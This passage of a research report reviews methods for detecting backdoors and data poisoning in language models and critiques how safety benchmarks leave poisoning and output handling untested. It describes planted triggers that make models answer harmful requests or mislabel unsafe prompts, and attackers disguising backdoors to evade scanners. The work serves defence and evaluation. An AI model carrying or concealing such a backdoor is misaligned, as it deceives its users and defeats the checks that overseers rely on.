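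Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger, so the tester can use the differences to search for it.

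To test the method, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. They scored the top ten groups on a scale where 1 is the best possible order. Scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8 across eight backdoors, while a random order would score about 0.02 or less. These scores measure how well the method points to the trigger in a model already known to be poisoned, so they are not detection rates.

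The choice of prompts probably helped. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of prompts by hand because they were close to triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. They say they built the pool without knowledge of the triggers. The language model that wrote the prompts had no such knowledge, but the researchers must have had some to choose those groups. A tester whose prompts covered the wrong subjects might see nothing unusual.

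The method also needs a clean model for comparison. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector with the same requirement, which checks whether a suspect model learns a new backdoor more readily than a clean one. The paper describes its defence as not relying on clean models, but its detection formula includes one.

### ToxScreen's 800 poisoned models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in July, removes some of these advantages. Its hypothetical tester has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model to compare with. The tester also doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

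Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in roughly 800 models, based on six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The triggers were a single word, a phrase, a group of names for the same politician, a style of slang, or simply the mention of a particular person. The planted behaviours were:

- answering harmful requests
- labelling harmful prompts as safe
- writing in a very negative tone
- writing negatively about one person

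They compared four ways of finding the trigger. Three built up a string that produced the bad behaviour by using gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. None of these three methods ever recovered a planted trigger. The methods found jailbreaks instead, strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

The fourth method was a simple look-up. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. With 24,000 candidates, this would almost never happen by chance.

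Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real tester would know neither the trigger nor its position, so this result should not be read as a 50% detection rate. The search also grows very quickly with the length of the trigger. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers, and trying every pair of those tokens would require about 86 billion.

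False alarms varied too much between models to summarize with a single rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the typical harmless candidate trigger made the model answer harmful requests 53% of the time. On one Qwen model that sorted prompts into safe and unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. The method may have missed some backdoors because they barely worked. For example, the best attempt to make OLMo-3-7B write negatively succeeded on only 5% of triggered prompts.

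To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how sensitive the unwanted behaviour was to the combination of input and weights. They compared this sensitivity, *σ*, with and without each candidate:

*ρ* = *σ* with the candidate ÷ *σ* without it

Planted triggers tended to have a low *ρ*, apparently because they bypass the model's normal refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates with *ρ* of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. This result is promising, but the cut-off needs testing on new models. The researchers already knew which candidates were real triggers, and the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 elsewhere.

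Hughes and colleagues suggest another warning sign, a change in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some poisoned models' scores changed by up to 10 percentage points. But they measured the change against a matching clean model, which the tester they imagine does not have.

The researchers think the most dangerous triggers are ones they didn't test, such as a model's recognition of the situation it is in. Nobody could find such a trigger by trying tokens one at a time. The researchers also leave open how to balance a test's effectiveness against its speed.

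### Testing with prompts alone

Someone who rents a model through a company's service can't inspect its weights. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, March 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner for code-writing models that doesn't need access to the weights. It relies on a poisoned model's tendency to write the rest of the attacker's insecure code once the first token is in place, even without the trigger.

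1. The tester chooses a security flaw and collects 20 pieces of unfinished code, each of which stops just before the line where the flaw could appear.
2. CodeScan adds one candidate token to all 20 pieces and lets the model finish them. It repeats this for the other tokens in a vocabulary.
3. It compares the structure of the 20 results, ignoring differences such as variable names. If the results share a structure, it keeps that structure for the next step.
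4. Another language model checks whether the shared structure contains the chosen flaw. If it does, CodeScan flags the model as poisoned.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models: 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion weights each, and six larger poisoned models. CodeScan flagged all 84 smaller poisoned models, which they report as 100% recall. Their precision figures imply that it recovered the wrong code in three of the 84, so it recovered the right code in about 96%. It raised false alarms on two of the 27 clean models (7.41%). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. A scan took just under an hour on average.

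In August, Hasan and Hossain published a much simpler test. They sent a model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then used each reply as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had seen in fine-tuning. They tried 20 opening messages on each of six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights, in both poisoned and clean versions.

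The test exposed five of the six poisoned models, although only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) reached a backdoor. Sending the same message repeatedly worked for one of the 120 pairs of message and model. Two chains on clean models raised false alarms, so 23 of 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92%.

That figure is less impressive when broken down by model. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, while the poisoned version raised only one alarm, so the test was no help for that model. Stopping after four steps would have avoided the false alarms and still detected the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain identified this cut-off from runs they had already done.

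Using more opening messages may not help with the models the test misses, because half the chains worked on Qwen-3 and none worked on Gemma-3. If every chain had a 19.2% chance of success on every model, 20 chains would expose about 99% of poisoned models.

### Planted backdoors may be easier to find

Hasan and Hossain also made their backdoors unusually easy to find. Backdoor examples made up 80% of their fine-tuning data, whereas the experiment on poisoned refusals needed only 0.37%. The planted response was the name of a type of attack, which a program could recognise by its keywords. The same check would have missed a model that gave the wrong return period for one sofa.

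Most of the ToxScreen models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, and the CodeScan models on data that was between 1% and 5% poisoned. A backdoor learned from a handful of documents among billions might be harder to detect, especially for a scanner that depends on memorisation. But some real backdoors could also be easier to detect, because a careless attacker might plant something cruder than researchers do.

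Scanners also work better when the tester knows what family of attack to expect. Yan and colleagues searched for the same three security flaws they had planted, using unfinished code from a dataset released with one of the attacks. They later got good results on two more flaws, but again had to name them in advance. This approach is reasonable for an auditor with a list of common vulnerabilities, but it won't find a flaw that isn't on the list.

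The older scanner BAIT shows that a good score on some models may not carry over to others. BAIT searches for continuations with nearly the same wording. According to Hasan and Hossain, it averaged 0.98 on 153 language models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Yan and colleagues ran it on clean code-writing models, it wrongly flagged 70% of them, because ordinary code repeats many phrases.

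An attacker who knows about a test can also try to defeat it. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to behave internally like a clean model whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest models, which the extra training ruined. Backdoors meant to suppress refusals worked on only about 9% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% without the disguise. Hiding a backdoor can therefore weaken it or ruin the model, but for some behaviours it might still work often enough for an attacker.

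### What an alarm means when poisoning is rare

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if few models are poisoned. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 code-writing models and 10 of them are poisoned. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that the scanner catches all 10 and, like CodeScan, raises a false alarm on 7.41% of clean models. It would flag:

10 + 9,990 × 0.0741 ≈ 750 models

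Only 10 of those 750 alarms, or 1.3%, would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share would rise to about 9%.

The scanner is still useful because it narrows 10,000 models to 750, and CodeScan gives reviewers the suspicious code so they can check whether the model tends to write it. A high score alone would be much harder to investigate. But a repository that deleted every flagged model would delete about 74 clean ones for each poisoned one.

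A model that passes the scan is very likely to be clean, but mainly because few models were poisoned to begin with. If the scanner caught 8 of the 10 poisoned models, 2 of the roughly 9,250 models that passed would be poisoned, or about 0.02%, compared with 0.1% before the scan. If the scanner could not detect the kind of backdoor that real attackers use, the risk after a clean result would still be about 0.1%.

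Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, describes a scanner that never clears a model, to avoid giving false reassurance. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, ran it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five poisoned models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", which was also its label for all 17 clean ones. The shop would therefore learn something from a "backdoored" verdict but almost nothing from a "suspicious" one. The lack of false "backdoored" verdicts is limited evidence of the scanner's accuracy, because no errors in 17 models is compatible with an error rate of up to 16% (by the same calculation as for the 1,000 messages), and because these models were also used to develop the scanner.

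### What signatures, records and filters can catch

Prevention and detection have different blind spots:

| What happened | Prevention | Test of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the file after the publisher signed it | Checking the signature catches any change | Catches it only if the new model shows signs the test looks for |
| The publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned pages | Filtering may remove the pages, but the signature will be valid | May catch a backdoor without access to the data |
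| The publisher planted a backdoor on purpose | The signature will be valid, and the provenance record may be false | May catch it |
| Someone edited one fact in the weights before release | Filtering can't help, because no training data was involved | Unlikely to catch it unless the tester asks about that fact |

A signature check takes little compute and almost never raises a false alarm by chance, so it is useful even when tampering is rare. But it only works if the organization running it gets the publisher's key or the expected hash from a source it trusts. As Tanveer points out, a hash supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the model is harmless.

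Data filtering can remove poison before any model learns it, which avoids retraining. It is also the only one of these defences that could stop a planted falsehood with no trigger from spreading to every model trained on the same collection. The shop can't filter the training data of a model that somebody else has already trained.

Provenance also affects how seriously to take an alarm. Suppose 5% of models from anonymous accounts are poisoned, instead of 0.1%. With the same scanner, the share of correct alarms would be:

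0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0741) ≈ 42%

The shop would then have good reason to choose another model after an alarm about a stranger's upload. An alarm about a signed release from a well-known laboratory would more likely be a mistake, but the shop should still investigate it before giving the model access to customers' orders.

Records of training data are most valuable after someone discovers poison. A developer who learns that a dataset contained planted pages can use the records to find every model trained on that dataset, including models that passed a scan.

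## What safety benchmarks and leaderboards measure and leave out

Few buyers will run a backdoor scanner themselves. The furniture shop is more likely to choose a model from a leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tests. The best-known safety benchmarks don't test for poisoning and barely test for improper output handling. Two smaller benchmarks publish scores under those names, but the scores measure something else.

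### Behaviour, application and history

A score could describe how a model behaves, whether an application built on it is secure, or where the model's data and weights came from. Most leaderboards cover only behaviour, which is by far the easiest to measure because one team can send the same prompts to dozens of models and judge the replies.

An application's security depends on code that the model's developer has probably never seen. If two furniture shops use the same model and only one encodes the model's replies, a security score for the model would be the same for both shops and wrong about at least one.

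Records are needed to trace the history of a model's data and weights, because its answers may not reveal it. The models that Sanderson and colleagues poisoned still refused almost every harmful request when the trigger was absent, so they would have scored well on a benchmark that counts refusals.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) makes part of this distinction. It classes harmful or deceptive outputs as content safety failures, and poisoning and supply-chain tampering as compromises of a model's or dataset's integrity. Unlike content failures, these compromises often aren't visible in the model's replies.

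### A hundred prompts and one question

Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) tried to cover the whole 2025 OWASP list in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. They assembled 100 adversarial prompts, ten for each entry, and gave them to ten Llama models. Five were general-purpose models and five were versions of Llama Guard, which is built to label messages as safe or unsafe.

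Shahin and Alsmadi asked the models to judge each prompt rather than carry it out. The question was "is this prompt safe or not?", and the reply could be at most ten tokens long. A program then searched the reply for the word "unsafe" and recorded a detected threat if the word appeared, or a miss otherwise.

They give results by OWASP entry for three of the general-purpose models:

| Model | Poisoning prompts detected | Output handling prompts detected | All 100 prompts |
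|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 70% | 90% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 50% | 90% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 40% | 90% | 54% |

These figures show how often a model recognised a suspicious prompt, which is useful in a filter that screens messages before they reach an assistant. But a poisoning score of 70% means only that the model labelled seven of ten prompts unsafe. Nobody examined its training data or searched the model for a trigger, and a model with a backdoor could have labelled all ten correctly.

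The 90% for output handling doesn't measure how an application handles the model's replies either, because the test never passed them to a web page, a database or a command shell. The shop would therefore score 90% both before and after fixing its help page.

Shahin and Alsmadi sometimes write as if they had measured vulnerability. They call the 8-billion-weight model "almost entirely vulnerable" to leakage of its system prompt, the hidden instructions an application gives a model, because it scored 0% in that category, labelling none of the ten prompts unsafe. The test did not check whether the model would reveal its instructions, and it might have refused.

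The keyword search would also have given no credit to a model that answered "No, this is not safe", because the reply doesn't contain "unsafe". Two other general-purpose models scored 0% on the 100 prompts. Neither had been tuned to follow instructions, so they may have failed to answer in the expected form. Shahin and Alsmadi acknowledge that the task suits the Guard models better, although four of those five detected a third of the prompts or fewer.

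### Nine out of ten, with no safe prompts

Ten prompts are also too few to measure even this skill precisely. For a detection rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's, with *z* = 1.96) is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nine out of ten, this gives about 60% to 98%. A model that scored 90% might therefore miss two in five similar prompts or almost none. For the poisoning prompts, the interval is about 40% to 89% for the model that detected seven and 17% to 69% for the one that detected four. These intervals overlap so much that the results are weak evidence of a difference between the models. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers chose the ten prompts and the calculation treats them as a random sample of all possible ones.

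More basically, the paper doesn't report a false alarm rate. This matters because a shop would soon switch off a filter that blocked one in five ordinary customer questions. The paper describes all 100 prompts as adversarial and gives only detection rates, so a program that printed "unsafe" every time would have scored 100%. The best model, a small Llama Guard, scored 76%. The 1-billion-weight model detected more than the 8-billion-weight one, but it may be better at recognising unsafe prompts or may just call more things unsafe. Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small specialised models often do better at security, but their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

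Other researchers had already dealt with this problem. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts that pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. One harmless prompt asks how to "kill" a Docker process, which is a routine programming task. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing does badly on XSTest. Adding harmless questions about training data and web pages could fix the Llama test in the same way.

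### Poisoning measured by toxic answers

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) tested whether teaching a model about computer security makes it less safe. They collected 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers on subjects such as malware and phishing, deliberately including malicious material. They fine-tuned seven open models with 3.8 to 70 billion weights on these pairs and compared each model before and after.

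The comparison used DeepEval, an open-source testing tool, with one language model writing the attack prompts and another judging the replies. Each model received a score for each entry on the 2025 OWASP list, from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Fine-tuning lowered the scores in every category. The score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 0.93 to 0.20 on data and model poisoning, and from 0.94 to 0.35 on improper output handling.

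The poisoning score came from prompts about bias, toxicity, illegal activity, graphic content and personal safety. With 11 ways of strengthening each kind of attack, such as encoding the text, that makes:

5 × 11 = 55 attacks

Poisoning can make a model give toxic or biased answers, so if a company fine-tunes a model on data from many contributors, a sharp drop in its score on this test would be a good reason to examine the data. The test could also detect a crude form of fine-tuning subversion that removes a model's safety behaviour for every user.

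But it does not measure poisoning in general. A model with a backdoor or a single planted falsehood could still score well, so the original Llama's 0.93 is no evidence that its training data was clean. A model with weak safety training would score badly even if nobody had tampered with it. ElZemity and colleagues could interpret the drop because they had the earlier model and knew what they had added, whereas a buyer usually sees only the finished model and one score.

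The output handling score matches its name even less closely. ElZemity and colleagues define improper output handling as the generation of unsafe, incorrect or harmful output because of poor filtering or validation, and they assess it as a "general vulnerability". OWASP's entry concerns what an application then does with the output. DeepEval generated attacks on the model and another model judged its replies, so the scores measure those replies, not how a browser or database would handle them.

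All ten categories got worse together, which is also suspicious. Fine-tuning on malicious examples could plausibly make a model more willing to comply with almost any request, which would lower all ten scores at once because they are based on adversarial prompts. ElZemity and colleagues evaluated supply chain risk only indirectly, through other categories such as poisoning, so at least some of the ten scores are not independent. They also warn that DeepEval and the judging model may introduce biases.

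### What the larger evaluations cover

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark from Stanford, combines five existing tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Kaiyom and colleagues based these categories on developers' acceptable use policies, which are rules about what users may do with a model. This probably explains why the benchmark leaves out poisoning and output handling. A policy can forbid users to request a scam email, but users don't request poisoned documents or unencoded replies. Kaiyom and colleagues write that HELM Safety cannot be used to designate a model as safe, because it does not cover every risk.

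The industry group MLCommons publishes another large benchmark, AILuminate. It grades chatbots on 12 kinds of hazardous content, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, mostly by comparing them with a reference system (*AILuminate*, 2025). Each test consists of one prompt and one reply. MLCommons says this limits the benchmark to hazards in the content of the reply.

MLCommons has also released a draft benchmark for security. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, test how well a model's safety training withstands jailbreaks. Their main measure is:

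resilience gap = share of safe replies normally − share of safe replies under attack

If 95% of a model's replies are safe normally and 80% are safe under attack, the gap is 15 percentage points. This gap is a sensible measure of jailbreak resistance, but it doesn't detect tampered weights or an unsafe web page.

Buyers may expect a test of "security" to cover more than jailbreak resistance. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a jailbreak test as a standard for measuring AI security. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) observe in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that people sometimes use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, which causes confusion. Using "security" to mean jailbreak resistance adds to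 that confusion.

CyberSecEval 4, a suite of tests from Meta, comes closest to testing output handling. Some of its tests measure how often a model writes insecure code, a problem the 2026 OWASP entry on output handling also mentions. Others, which *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) introduced, connect the model to a code interpreter that runs the code the model writes. The interpreter is a sink, but these tests measure how well the model prevents malicious use of it. An application would still need to isolate the interpreter in case the model failed.

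Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation of Meta's suite, reports results for five models released between August 2025 and March 2026. When asked to write code, the models produced a detectable security flaw in 33% to 49% of cases. Each model attempted only 45 of the 1,916 tasks, so their order means little. Inspect Evals presents the figures as a check on its software, not as a ranking.

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies instead of individual models. None of its 37 indicators is named for poisoning or output handling. One covers whether a company stops people from using fine-tuning to disable a model's safeguards, which is close to fine-tuning subversion. The institute says it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it.

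| Evaluation | Poisoning | Output handling | Reason given for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, by Kaiyom and colleagues | No test | No test | Only a general statement that it does not cover all risks |
| AILuminate safety test, by MLCommons | No test | No test | Single replies limit it to hazardous content |
| AILuminate jailbreak test, by Goel and colleagues | No test | No test | None specific to these risks; the stated purpose is measuring jailbreak resistance |
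| CyberSecEval 4, by Meta | No test | Partly, through insecure code and misuse of a code interpreter | None in its list of tests |
| CyberSecEval 4, as adapted by Inspect Evals | No test | Partly, through insecure code | Explains two other omissions, but not these |
| AI Safety Index, by the Future of Life Institute | No named indicator; one on fine-tuning safeguards is related | No named indicator | Companies rarely disclose how they protect weights |
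| Llama test, by Shahin and Alsmadi | In name, through ten prompts to classify | In name, through ten prompts to classify | Does not apply |
| CyberLLMInstruct, by ElZemity and colleagues | In name, through toxic and similar replies | In name, as a general vulnerability | Does not apply |

Laboratories also publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, its limits and the tests its developer ran. These cards could cover more than a leaderboard does, because the developer has the training data and controls its own applications. But they are hard to compare. Kaiyom and colleagues found in 2024 that developers who reported safety results generally used a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. A buyer therefore has to check each model's card. A useful entry on poisoning would explain how the developer screened its data or searched the finished model for backdoors, rather than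 only report a high refusal rate.

### Why a leaderboard might leave them out

Benchmark teams have good reasons not to score output handling. They test the model, and output handling happens in the software that other people build around it. They could measure how often a model writes scripts or database commands, but a model that never wrote any would be useless to many customers.

A leaderboard for poisoning would do little to distinguish models, because probably few of the leading ones have a backdoor that anyone could find. Almost every entry would read "nothing found". A reported backdoor might well be a false alarm, and publishing it could seriously damage a company that had done nothing wrong. The benchmark's maintainers would also have no list of which models have backdoors to check their results against.

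A poorly designed score may be worse than none, because a manager who sees 90% beside "output handling" might decide not to pay for a review of the shop's help page. Even a well-designed score depends heavily on the choice of prompts. When Kaiyom and colleagues added automatically generated jailbreak text to the harmful requests in one test, nine models' scores fell by 25.9% on average. If scores can change that much for a risk well suited to testing with prompts, a poisoning score based on a few prompts deserves very little trust.

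### Why leaving them out has a cost

One reason to include poisoning and output handling in safety benchmarks is that scores can affect what people buy and what developers work on. MLCommons says its benchmarks help to "inform purchasers", and it wants developers to use the results to set goals. If a company gets a better grade for refusing harmful requests but no credit for tracing its training data, its managers have a reason to prioritize refusals.

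A benchmark's gaps also carry over into evaluations that use its scores. The AI Safety Index uses HELM Safety as part of its evidence on current harms. The index's previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) listed average HELM Safety scores of 0.98 for OpenAI's model and 0.97 for Anthropic's. A buyer could treat the 0.01 difference as meaningful without realising that neither score covers poisoning. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production, but a procurement spreadsheet may omit that caveat.

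Some of the tests that benchmarks include have also become less informative. Stanford AIMS marks both XSTest and *HarmBench*, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, as saturated. This generally means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Some of the effort of rerunning these tests could go into risks that nobody measures.

A model's score can't describe an application built on it, but evaluators can test applications directly, and many companies buy a finished assistant instead of a bare model. Researchers can likewise test scanners on models they have poisoned themselves, even if a leaderboard has no known poisoned models.

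On balance, leaderboards are right not to publish a single number for poisoning or output handling, because buyers would misread any number now available. Not mentioning these risks at all is harder to defend. *AILuminate* includes a good test of whether a benchmark is misleading, which is to ask if a reasonable person would believe it covers something it doesn't. A benchmark with "security" in its title that doesn't mention poisoning or output handling could easily fail that test.

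### Five ways to report them

| Method | Does it exist? | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test applications with sinks that record what they receive | The technique exists; none of the larger evaluations above uses it | A new set-up for each application, and new tests after changes | The result covers one version of one application |
| Use scanners validated on planted backdoors | Yes, as research tools | Computing time, and often access to the weights | Unfamiliar backdoors may escape |
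| Disclose provenance | Partly; some models have open training data | Record-keeping and loss of commercial secrecy | Records can be false, or accurately list a poisoned source |
| Have outsiders audit the training for poisoning | Mostly a proposal | Skilled staff and access to confidential data | Nobody has shown that an audit would reliably find a backdoor |
| Print "not tested" beside the risk | Yes for untested systems; a proposal for untested risks | Almost nothing | It gives no information about the size of the risk |

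Application testing gives the clearest answer. A tester would set up a copy of the shop's website and open it in an automated browser that logs every script it runs and every outside server it contacts. The tester would then send harmless marker text through the chat window and the documents the assistant reads. If the marker runs as code, the page has the flaw.

This test is less reliable with the real model, which may not repeat the marker. The tester can temporarily replace the model with a simple program that always returns the marker. The test then measures only the application, and the result still holds if the shop changes models. A separate test with the real model would show how easily an outsider can get such text into a reply.

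Realistic test environments take work to build. Inspect Evals left out a test of autonomous attacks because the prototype simulated the results of commands instead of running them against a real target, and a test of automatic repairs because the prototype could not confirm that a repair worked. A shared benchmark for output handling would probably have to start with widely used products, such as ready-made chat windows, where one test could help thousands of customers. Most of those customers would still have to test whatever they had changed.

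Ranking scanners makes more sense than ranking models, because researchers can count how many of the models they have poisoned themselves a scanner finds and how many clean models it wrongly flags. ToxScreen is a step towards such a ranking. A leaderboard could then show that a scanner with a known record had found nothing in a particular model, and list the kinds of backdoor that scanner can detect.

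The computing cost may be modest. CodeScan took just under an hour per model, and Inspect Evals estimated that running its whole suite once would cost between $29 and $213 per model. For scanners that need a model's weights, getting access to them is a bigger obstacle. Publishing the scanner also lets attackers test their backdoors against it. MLCommons keeps 12,000 of its prompts private to stop developers from training on the test, and a scanner's maintainers could keep some of their poisoned models secret for the same reason. That would make the published detection rate more trustworthy but would not stop an attacker from running the scanner.

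*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the provenance of training data to guard against poisoning, and treating output as untrusted and using a sandbox to handle it safely. A tester can't tell from a model's answers whether these measures are in place, which is a good argument for publishing records alongside scores. Full disclosure is possible. The OLMo model's training data is open, which is partly why the AILuminate team chose it as a control. Companies with closed models could disclose less, such as the date of each data collection and whether they checked hashes on download. But the Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

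**Outside audits.** An auditor could check such claims against the records, look at who had changed the training code, and test the filters with a few planted documents. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* treats the best techniques for data filtering and "alignment audits", which examine a model for hidden aims, as an open research question. The techniques would need to find or remove a wide range of poisoning attacks cheaply and without more false alarms. Treating the question as open is sensible, because an auditor would find poisoned documents as hard to spot as the developer does.

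Other kinds of outside checks are more developed. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits in its safety framework. Goel and colleagues list the records an auditor should receive with a jailbreak result, including the benchmark version, the settings and a log of prompts and replies. Those records would help an auditor confirm that the test was run as described, but they don't cover the training data.

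Benchmark teams could mark the risks they don't cover as "not tested." AILuminate already has a similar rule. If a developer changes a system prompt after testing, the developer must present the new version as untested. A model's entry might read "Poisoning: not tested. Output handling: not tested, because it depends on the application." With that reason included, readers would know whom to ask about output handling.

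Benchmark teams could add this mark immediately, and it would prevent the most likely misunderstanding. It has to appear beside the score because few buyers will read a list of limitations late in a technical report. A checklist published with AILuminate shows that its first version did not include one proposed safeguard, a prominent statement that the benchmark covers few of the possible inputs.

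A "not tested" mark could also become an excuse for never developing a test. MLCommons requires companies to label results from old versions of AILuminate as obsolete. A benchmark team could put a similar time limit on the mark and, when it expired, either add a test or explain why there still isn't one.
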